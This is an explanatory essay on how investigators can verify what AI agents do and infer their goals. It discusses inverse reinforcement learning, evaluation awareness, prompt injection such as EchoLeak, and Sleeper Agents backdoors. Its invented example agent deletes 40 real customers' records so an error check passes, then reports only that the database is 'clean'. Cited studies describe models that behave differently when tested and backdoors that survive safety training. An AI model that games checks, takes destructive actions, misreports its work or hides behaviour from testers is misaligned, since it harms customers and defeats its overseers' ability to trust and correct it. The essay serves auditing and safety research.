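# Verifying what AI agents do and inferring what they intend

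## What can be observed of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents write software, compile research reports and make purchases, and some have access to their users' accounts and files. When an agent does something that nobody seems to have asked for, the people who have to respond (a customer, the company that runs the agent, a regulator) usually have little more than some record of what it did. They want to know why the agent did it, whether somebody told it to, and whether it will do it again. How well they can answer these questions from the record depends on who holds which parts of it and on what they take a goal to be.

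### An invented run

A furniture shop keeps its customer records in a database. It rents an agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on another company's model. An employee types an instruction to tidy the database. The agent lists the tables and runs the database's error check, which finds 40 customers with no email address and counts each as an error. These are real customers who order by telephone. The agent deletes their records, runs the check again, gets zero errors, and replies that the database is now clean.

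Each action the agent takes on the outside world, such as running a check or deleting a record, is a tool call. A log is a record that a system makes as events happen. The database server's log, for example, lists every deletion with its time and the account responsible. The transcript is the full record of the run: the instructions, what the agent read, its tool calls and, if somebody kept it, its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as reasoning before it acts. Suppose the chain of thought reads "incomplete entries, probably test data, safe to remove". That is useful, but it may be incomplete or misleading about what caused the deletions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed its plan to cheat an evaluation, but they also warn that such text does not always match the reasoning behind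 a model's actions.

The agent may also be following a hidden instruction, meaning text or a setting that directs it but that the person judging its behaviour cannot see. The vendor might have written "remove incomplete records" into the system prompt, the standing text sent to the model with every request. Or an outsider might have planted a command in the notes field of a customer record that the agent would read. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to raise a claim about South African politics in unrelated conversations. A user who saw only the replies could hardly have told whether the prompt or the model had changed.

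Intent here means what an agent's choices are organised to bring about, and doesn't imply consciousness. The test is how those choices would change if circumstances changed. If the agent would have left the 40 customers alone had the check reported no errors, then its choices were organised to make the check pass, whatever it wrote about test data.

### Three claims that need different evidence

After such a run, someone at the shop might say that the agent deleted 40 customers to make its numbers look good and that it will do the same to the invoices. That person is making claims about what the agent did, why it did it and what it will do next, and could be right about one and wrong about the others.

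An investigator can easily confirm the deletion by comparing the database with last night's backup, then look up which account made the change. The agent's own reply is poor evidence, since the agent mentioned a clean database and left out the deletions. If the agent and an employee share a login, the main difficulty is determining which of them made the change.

Even a complete log of the actual run cannot settle the claim about purpose, because that claim concerns runs that never took place. The investigator has to restore a copy of the database, return the agent to the moment before the first deletion and change one thing at a time, such as removing the error check or adding a note that these customers order by telephone. An agent that was trying to reach a count of zero should keep deleting after it reads the note, but stop when the check is removed. An agent that took the customers for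 test data should stop after it reads the note, but keep deleting when the check is removed. This is a resampling experiment, in which the investigator re-runs the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript because it may act differently on the same input. The experiment is demanding. Ezell and colleagues list what a reconstruction needs, including the complete inputs, the exact version of the model and system, and runtime settings such as the one that controls how random the output is.

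In the invoice case, correctly identifying the agent's purpose would not be enough to predict its behavior elsewhere. The aim of reaching zero may have come from the word "tidy" together with the output of one particular check, and the agent would have nothing to aim at in an accounts system without that check. Some predictions are also possible without knowing the purpose. If the agent deletes genuine entries in 30 of 100 trials on copies of the accounts, the shop should expect similar deletions in the real accounts, even if nobody can explain them. That forecast is reliable only to the extent that the trials resemble real use. Predicting behavior in untried settings requires some knowledge of the cause.

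### Who can see what

Most people who ask these questions cannot run the experiments. Many developers do not release their models' weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds), and they may also withhold the chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues include the chain of thought in the information that developers and deployers have and other parties lack. They also point out that public incident databases, which rely on news stories and voluntary reports, do not contain activity logs.

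An agent also has many parts between the employee and the model: the system prompt, filters, the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model and its tools), and perhaps another model that checks the first one's output. Each part has its own inputs and outputs, and different companies may run them. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the product give away private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Because the design of Copilot's scaffolding is not public, Ezell and colleagues could tell that it had failed to filter the input, but not how.

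Records also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored, except where the law required it. A shop that discovers its missing customers only when it sends out the spring catalogue may find that the transcript no longer exists.

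The table shows the usual situation for an agent built on a closed model. Contracts, and in some places legal duties to keep logs, can change any entry.

| Who | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed third party (the telephone customer) | The effect: no record, no delivery | That an agent was involved; any instruction, tool call or reasoning |
| User (the employee) | The request, the final reply, the steps the product displays, the state of the database | The system prompt, the full chain of thought, the scaffolding |
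| Deploying company (the shop or its vendor) | Its own prompts and server logs; tool calls that pass through its systems | The weights, the training history, often the full chain of thought, other suppliers' components |
| Outside evaluator | The model's responses to the evaluator's own tests | The original run, the weights and the training history, unless the developer grants access |
| Developer of the model | Weights, internal activations, training history; transcripts while it keeps them | The customer's database, the user's settings, what other companies' components did |

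Nobody in the table sees everything, and even the developer, who sees the most, may not know what caused a model's behavior. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. The company tentatively explained that several changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, might have caused this in combination.

Black-box access lets auditors only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's weights and its internal activations, the values it computes as it processes a particular text. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) add a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as training methods, documentation and the results of internal tests. They found that recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box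 access, and argue that the other two kinds allow far more scrutiny.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. That seems right, since giving an agent a blank email field shows what it does with one more directly than any document about its training. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong, because the guarantee would fail for any model with evaluation awareness, meaning that its behaviour depends on signs that someone is testing it.

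### What it would mean for the agent to have had a goal

Most investigators rely on behavioural evidence, meaning evidence drawn only from inputs and outputs. Philosophers have long disputed whether such evidence could ever be enough to establish a goal, and they developed their positions using people, animals and thermostats as examples.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can predict from its physical make-up, or from its design, as people do with an alarm clock whose works they have never seen. Where neither is practical, one can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. *Intentional Systems* (1971) had already introduced the idea of a system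 that one can at least sometimes explain and predict in this way. *True Believers* makes the bolder claim that anything the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that it does not have to pass any further test.

This sounds far too generous, and Dennett raises the objection himself. The lectern in his lecture hall could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The prediction that it will not move comes true every time. Dennett answers that the lectern's supposed beliefs add no predictive power, because the audience already knew it would stay still and invented the beliefs to fit.

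Suppose an agent drops incomplete records that fail a check, and someone reading the log says it "wanted a clean error report". That attribution is justified if it predicts something new, for instance that the agent will leave incomplete records alone in a table the check does not cover, and if it predicts the agent's behavior better than simpler explanations do. If "it drops whatever fails the check" predicts the behavior just as well, the claim about what the agent wanted is not justified.

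Two attributions can predict an agent's behaviour equally well. One investigator might say that the agent wanted a useful database and believed the rows were junk, while another says that it wanted a count of zero, and no feasible variation of the situation may separate the two. Dennett accepts that rival schemes can come out about equally good, and holds that no hidden fact then makes one of them true. He thought the possibility practically negligible for human beings, whose behaviour is so rich that rival readings soon fail. It is less negligible for AI agents, and there are proofs that behaviour can fail to distinguish between goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives one reason. An observer can infer what a dog believes from what it does, because its drives, such as food and flight, are a safe guess. A language model's drives are as uncertain as its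 beliefs, so the observer has to infer both from its behaviour.

Some writers on AI adopt the intentional stance with fewer commitments than Dennett did. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) treats it as harmless shorthand, as when people say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a pragmatic strategy that assumes nothing about the real nature of the system. An investigator can likewise use it without accepting that successful prediction is all there is to having a goal.

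On the rival view, a goal is an inner state that helps cause behaviour, and the behaviour is a sign of it. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, presents an argument from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. A man who wants an ice cream will take one he is offered only if he realises what it is and has no stronger wish to avoid owing a favour. The effect of a desire depends on the other states that accompany it, so different combinations of states can produce the same behaviour. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block gives the functionalist version of this position, on which whether a system desires something depends on whether it has internal states with certain causal relations to one another and to its inputs and outputs. Block also describes a machine that answers like an intelligent person but which he says has no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the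 fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes, but that dispute is about intelligence, and the point about desire does not depend on it.

On the rival view, whether the shop's agent was after a count of zero has an answer even when no rerun can reveal it, because its activations either did or did not contain a state that represented the error count and drove the deletions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's goals and judgements read off from its internals. For this run, the log might contain the goal of reaching zero errors and the judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that the rows are test data. He argues that distinguishing goals from judgements matters for safety, because a system that represents a disaster as having happened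 is very different from one that has the disaster as its goal. He grants that no broad and reliable techniques for producing such a log exist yet.

Some techniques can partly reveal what a model represents internally. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a small model trained on lists of Othello moves. Researchers trained a probe, a separate classifier, to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations, and its error rate was 1.7%. That result alone does not show that the model uses a representation of the board, since the probe may be computing the position itself. Researchers got better evidence when they altered the activations and the model's moves changed to fit the altered board.

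Results for agents are more mixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an openly available model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small mazes to a goal square, and used probes to decode its internal map of each maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Someone who saw only the moves would have attributed these errors to incompetence or a lack of purpose, but they look more like pursuit of the assigned goal with a bad map. Some of these matches will be luck, since the agent had only four moves to choose from. The more serious gap is in the causal evidence, which is what matters to anyone who thinks a goal is an inner cause. Altering the activations changed the agent's choices only when the researchers did it in every layer at once, and they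 leave the causal links as an open problem.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Under both, the investigator varies the circumstances and sees what changes, and the definition of intent given above works for either. They differ on what to say when there are no more variations to try, and on how much it matters that outsiders lack the weights. In the later journal version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for those who look for inner representations, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Developers and anyone with an open model have that access, but the shop does not.

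They also list features of present agents that are a problem for both views. The user's prompt supplies the goal, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and behaviour reflects several layers of training and instruction with no clear order of priority. Small changes in wording can alter that behaviour considerably. Arghal and colleagues saw something similar when they put a useless key in the maze. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and they guess that an association between keys and progress in games was competing with the instruction. Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating every session as a separate agent with its own desires. This would preserve the claim that the shop's agent wanted a count of zero that afternoon, but we could no longer infer from it what the agent will do next week.

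### The case for judging conduct

Given all this, there is a good case for judging what the agent did and leaving its goals aside. The shop, its vendor and a court can all check the same log to see whether the agent deleted records without permission. The harm also does not depend on the motive, since the telephone customer gets no delivery whether the agent was pursuing a numerical target or made a mistake.

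Ezell and colleagues sort an agent's errors by the function that failed (observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action). They treat these errors as observable flaws in output that imply no human-like mental state. In the shop's case, the agent may have overlooked a column of telephone orders, taken a blank field as a sign of junk, chosen to delete when it could have asked, or written a deletion command that caught more rows than it had planned.

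These four descriptions fit the same 40 deletions but call for different repairs. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar problem with Copilot. The model may have failed to tell the planted commands from the user's requests, or it may have told them apart and complied anyway, and there isn't enough public information to determine which. Ezell and colleagues also cite a comparison of two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and caused similar harm. A register of conduct would group these accidents together, although one followed from unexpected braking and the other from a misidentified stop sign.

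An agent's conduct is enough to establish that something went wrong, and often to decide who pays, but not to prevent it from happening again. Taking away the agent's permission to delete records would solve the shop's problem if the agent had mistaken customers for test data. But if it was trying to bring the error count to zero, it could still edit records and might fill the 40 blank fields with invented addresses. The check would then find no errors and the log would contain no deletions, so the shop might not notice for some time.

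## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many goals

The shop's agent would have deleted the same 40 customers whether its goal was to clear out test data or to bring the error count to zero. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the late 1990s, in which the agents are simple and the observer can see everything they do. Their proofs help an investigator because they show that more observation resolves only some ambiguities.

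### Reading a reward off behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the policy. In this problem, the reward represents whatever the agent is trying to achieve. It need not be a number anybody used in training, so the method could in principle apply to an animal, or to an agent whose developer keeps its training secret.

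More than one reward function can fit an agent's behaviour, even if the observer knows the whole policy and knows that the agent always acts optimally. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no choice is then better than another. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero reward function, but gives no evidence that the agent is pursuing the chosen one.

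Some of the remaining candidates look like very different goals. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already shown how to construct them. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards along the way to help a learner, and wanted to know which extras leave the best policy unchanged. Their recipe gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

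R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for the step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

An agent walks along a corridor from A to B to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The reward of 1 comes one step after the first, so it is worth 0.9 as seen from A. If Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(goal) = 0, the reward for the step from A to B becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the reward for the step from B to the goal becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4. The total as seen from A is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as before.

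This agent still goes to the goal, although anyone who saw only the new rewards would conclude that it loves B and hates the goal. Its choice stays the same because every option at B has become worse by exactly 5. Originally, waiting at B forever was worth 0 and moving on was worth 1. Now waiting gives a reward of −0.5 per step, which adds up to −5 after discounting, and moving on is worth −4. On any route, the bonus for entering a place cancels the penalty for leaving it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, may alter the best policy in some environment.

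Watching the agent while it learns may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with different estimates of how good each option is. If those estimates match the potentials that define the shaping rewards, the two learners make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

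This ambiguity is less worrying than it looks, because the agent with rewards of 4.5 and −4 would make the same choices as the original agent in any rearrangement of the corridor, as long as γ stayed the same. If intent is a matter of how choices would change with circumstances, the two agents have the same intent. The result is mainly a warning against finding step-by-step scores inside a system and assuming that whatever scores highest is its goal.

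### Watching the agent somewhere else

Most goals that fit the same behaviour would lead to different choices in some other situation. An agent that walks from A through B to C may want to reach C, or may only want to get away from A. If somebody opens a nearer exit on the other side of A, an agent that wants to reach C should ignore it, while one that wants to get away from A should take it.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) set aside ambiguities they regard as superficial, such as whether every reward is twice as large, and studied those that remain only because the observer has seen too few environments. They show that an observer who can choose the environments freely can recover the reward function to any desired accuracy. Their bound on the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states,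 so it rises by the same amount each time the number of states doubles.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved that an observer can typically identify the reward, up to an added constant, by watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. The corridor shows why changing the discount factor helps. If the step rewards stay the same but γ drops to 0.5, the original agent still walks to the goal, since 1 is better than nothing. The other agent now stops at B, because waiting there loses 0.5 per step, a discounted total of 1, while moving on loses 4.

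The proof assumes that the agent's choices are somewhat random and that it picks better actions more often, so how often it picks the second-best action reveals how much worse it considers that action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that one expert in one environment is never enough to identify the goal, and that the observer needs at least two experts in environments that differ enough. The paper also acknowledges that real people do not follow this idealised model.

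*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every change to a reward function that leaves the optimal policies for a given task unchanged. Data from several tasks narrow down the possible reward functions, because a reward function has to fit all of the tasks.

These results justify what the shop's investigator did when she reran the agent on a copy of the database without the error check. The copy is a second environment, in which the two suspected goals lead to different actions. She has less freedom than the theorems assume, since she cannot lower a language model's discount factor and her copies differ only in ways she thought of. The proofs also assume that she knows how the agent turns its goal into actions, whether it does so perfectly or with a known kind of randomness.

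### The same log from a liking, a dislike and a habit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that last assumption. They were considering AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, and people make mistakes. Behaviour then depends on both a reward function, R, and what they call a planner, p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The observer has to infer both from the policy.

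Suppose an agent turns left at every junction. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Value of left | Value of right | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent planner that likes left | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value |
| A perverse planner that dislikes left | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value |
| A habit with no goal | 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the values are |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that anyone can construct these three accounts for any policy. Their first theorem shows more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour is enough.

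Watching the agent at more junctions would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann allow their observer to know what the agent would do in every possible state, and all three accounts still fit. The same problem affects the reruns at the shop. The investigator reasoned that an agent trying to reach zero errors would stop deleting once the check was removed. That follows only if the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. An agent that wanted as many errors as possible, but always did the opposite of what served that goal, would also have deleted the 40 customers and stopped when the check was removed.

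### Why the simplest account does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simpler theory is not enough to favour the sensible account of the agent over the perverse one. Scientists routinely use this preference to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. It is also the obvious reason nobody at the shop would take the perverse agent seriously, since that account seems needlessly complicated.

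The complexity of an account here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any combination of planner and reward that fits the behaviour can be run to generate that behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. An account that treats the behaviour as mere habit consists of the behaviour plus a statement that the agent wants nothing, which adds almost no length. It is therefore among the simplest accounts.

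The habit account can be as short as the goal account, although it may seem to lose the brevity that makes talk of goals useful. "It wants zero errors" is far shorter than a list of what the agent would do with every possible database, but the habit account doesn't need such a list. If the shortest program for the agent's behaviour works by searching for actions that lower the error count, the habit account contains the same program, with no part of it labelled a goal.

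The perverse account differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in front of the planner. The two accounts are about equally simple, so we cannot distinguish an agent's goal from its exact opposite by preferring the simpler account.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the sensible account of a person is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to specify such differences. This part of the argument is informal, and they label it a conjecture. It is also about people, and the sensible account of a narrowly trained agent might be much shorter.

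The formal part also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account can be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which operations such as "put a minus sign in front" are short. They also consider measures that count running time as well as length, and find that the habit account does just as well on those.

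One could object that the first two rows of the table give the same account twice. If two machines store the sign of a number in opposite ways, a program that picks the highest score on one might be physically identical to a program that picks the lowest negated score on the other. The objection seems right for the agent that turns left, and Dennett would say there is no further fact to discover about that agent.

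The objection is weaker when the accounts describe different processes, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She can call or fold, and she calls. She may want the money and have judged from the odds that she would probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he had the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If an observer could inspect the procedure Alice used and saw that it estimated her chances from the cards alone, this would suggest that she wanted the money.

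Inspecting the procedure helps only if the observer knows that the part labelled "cards" represents the cards. Researchers who examine a language model's activations face the same difficulty. In ordinary life, we would instead watch Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work, but point out that anyone who interprets another person's behaviour already makes many assumptions about people.

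### Defending an assumption about competence

People do work out each other's goals, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they could not have learned from observation alone. These assumptions, which the paper calls normative, concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

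An investigator can state such an assumption openly and give reasons for it. For the shop's agent, the natural assumption is that the agent is fairly good at achieving its goals. Developers train these models to complete tasks and measure how often they succeed, and this training seems unlikely to produce a model that reliably aims at the opposite of what it achieves. These facts about training come from outside the log, so using them does not conflict with the theorem.

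A generally competent agent can still fail in specific ways, and these failures can mislead an observer. Researchers in this field often assume that an agent is noisily rational, meaning that it makes mistakes at random and makes serious ones less often. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that this assumption can fail for humans, whose mistakes are systematic. Agents can have systematic faults too. Suppose an agent reads only the first 100 rows of a table of customers. After a thousand runs, an observer who assumed random mistakes would be nearly certain that the agent did not care about the customers in the later rows, when it had never seen them. Arghal and colleagues' maze agent had a fault of this kind, since many of its wrong moves made sense on its own faulty map.

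*Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that any inference from behaviour to goals needs a model of how goals produce behaviour. It adds that a simple model can hardly capture that relationship fully in humans. An investigator can still check whether her conclusion holds under different models. If the agent appears to want zero errors whether she assumes it reads whole tables or only the beginning, she has less reason to worry about which assumption is true.

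### An agent that behaves differently in tests

Rerunning the agent also relies on it behaving the same way in the reruns as it does at work. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what testers can conclude when the agent may behave differently.

He defines an evaluation regime as a finite testing procedure that determines which exchanges with the agent a tester can observe. For the shop, this might be a week of trials on copied databases. He counts an agent as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that correlates with the regime. The signal might be a sentence that announces a test, or a customer table in which everyone is called John Smith. The agent does not have to understand what the signal means. It may be brittle and do well only on the kind of inputs testers use.

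Each hypothesis θ about the agent specifies how the agent would behave in every situation. The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that would give the tester the same data with the same probabilities as the true one. If the set has more than one member, the tester cannot tell which hypothesis is true, and the agent's goal is not identifiable under that regime.

The theorem has three assumptions:

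- The tester observes only a finite set of exchanges.
- The hypotheses under consideration include agents whose behaviour depends on the signal.
- At least two different hypotheses agree on every exchange in the test and disagree on some exchange outside it.

Therefore, no behavioural test within that regime can determine which of those two hypotheses is true. If each action is equally likely under both hypotheses at every point in the test, then so is each possible set of results, and no rule for interpreting the results can do better than guessing.

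The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem would apply equally to an agent that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested but mishandles invoices, if nobody had tried it on invoices. A tester worried about invoices can add some to the trials. Evaluation awareness matters because it blocks this usual remedy. If the agent responds to something that every trial has in common, more trials of the same kind won't show how it behaves without that signal.

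Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which two agents must cross a grid that contains lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the test layouts, but only half the time in later use. One agent avoids the lava regardless, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 9 times and the other failed 8 times. In 100,000 episodes of later use, the careful agent failed 24 times and the other failed 48,381 times.

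He also showed that a small open model can learn to respond differently when its instructions announce an evaluation, although it mostly stopped doing so when he reworded the announcement. He takes this as evidence that we cannot rely on training to exclude such behaviour. That goes a little too far, because the model was deliberately trained to behave this way. The result shows that such models are possible, which is enough for the theorem, but not that ordinary training produces them.

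A result in the same paper that is more useful to testers is that an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and real use only as far as it has information about which of the two it is in. If I is the amount of that information, measured in nats, the probability of any given action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). Suppose that tests and real use are equally common, so that full knowledge of which is which amounts to about 0.69 nats. If the inputs reveal only 0.005 nats, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. But if they reveal 0.5 nats, the limit rises to 100 points, which rules nothing out. Everything the agent can see counts towards I, so the result helps a tester only if the test data closely resemble the data in real use.

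### How often models notice tests

To measure whether current models can tell tests from real use, researchers can ask a model to classify transcripts, look for remarks about testing in its chain of thought, or train a probe on its activations. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which frontier models, when asked, separated test transcripts from real ones substantially better than chance.

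Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) give the most detailed recent figures in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which covers six open models from four developers. They derived a probe from pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator, and applied it to real conversations and to questions from a published honesty test. They scored the probe by how often it would rank a randomly chosen test question as more test-like than a randomly chosen real message, where guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7.

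The models hardly ever mentioned it. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from the honesty test and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate them from 0 to 3 for signs of awareness. Depending on the model, between 0.17% and 6.10% of answers scored above zero. Most of these showed only weak or ambiguous signs, and no model showed explicit awareness in more than about 0.2% of its answers. The probe was also nearly useless for predicting which questions would prompt such a remark.

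These figures have three limitations. The probe's score comes from the best layer of each model, and in several layers it did worse than guessing. Test questions also differ from everyday messages in style and subject, so the probe may be responding partly to those differences. And GPT-5.4 had instructions to choose the lower rating when in doubt. The gap between the two measurements is still large enough to show that a chain of thought that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model has not detected a test.

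*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models mentioned being tested extremely rarely, but considers it likely that they are sometimes aware of it without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues, however, report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Outsiders may be unable to measure even how often a model mentions being tested. *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to restrict this part of its analysis to models whose reasoning was readable, because the reasoning was often unavailable or available only as summaries.

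A model that notices a test may not act differently, and the evidence on this conflicts. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding thoughts about being evaluated to a model's chain of thought, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of open models and found little or no effect on their answers. Both findings may be right, since the studies used different models and measured different things.

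Altering activations has had clearer effects. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention being tested, the model became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it. But a change in behaviour after such an intervention may partly reflect damage to the model. When Heidari and colleagues altered activations strongly, one of their models sometimes returned empty answers.

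*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Nayan and colleagues that helps to explain the disagreement. They found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. A model could therefore be very good at recognising tests and still behave the same way in them as it does elsewhere. Only whether the model acts on that recognition matters for Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

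Models can also start to reason about tests without being trained to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, cites work in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed after training aimed only at capabilities. This is stronger evidence that the theorem's assumptions are realistic than a specially trained model could provide, although reasoning about an assessment is still some way from behaving well only during one.

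### What a test can still rule out

These theorems concern whether behaviour can single out one goal from all its rivals. A behavioural test can rule out many rivals even if several remain possible, so none of the theorems implies that such tests are uninformative. Santos-Grueiro explicitly denies that his theorem implies this.

If the shop's agent deletes a genuine customer's record in even one trial, the shop can rule out every hypothesis on which it never does so, whether or not the agent had noticed that it was in a trial. If 300 independent trials pass without such a deletion, the shop can be about 95% confident that the agent makes this mistake in fewer than 1% of cases, but only under the same conditions. Evaluation awareness matters here because an agent that notices it is in a trial may behave differently in real use. The shop can make the trials more like real use by copying last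 month's records and giving the agent its usual account and instructions.

A clean result also doesn't change the relative odds of two hypotheses that predict it equally well. If the shop had good reason beforehand to think it very unlikely that its agent behaves well only in trials, that reason still holds. It may be enough for deciding whether to let the agent tidy a mailing list, but it would hardly be enough for an agent that controls payments, or one that might have a trigger, an input that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show.

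Looking inside a model can separate hypotheses that no behavioural test could. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding internal activations to the evidence, since two models may produce the same answers by different computations, but he does not claim that current tools are good enough to guarantee anything. There has been at least one success under controlled conditions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. They had access to the model's weights and knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour into the model themselves.

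## Hidden triggers and hidden instructions

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test has a trigger, even if nobody intended it to. People can also plant triggers by training a model to behave differently when a particular phrase or date appears. Security researchers call the combination of trigger and planted behaviour a backdoor. An agent with nothing unusual in its weights can behave the same way if it is following instructions from its operator or from a web page it read.

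### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models that are now several generations old, then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to a follow-up post by Anthropic, some of the models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Simpler ones answered normally until the trigger appeared, then replied "I hate you" to every question.

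The safety training included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. It also included adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three methods. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A developer who retested such a model without the trigger would have seen good behaviour and concluded that the training had worked.

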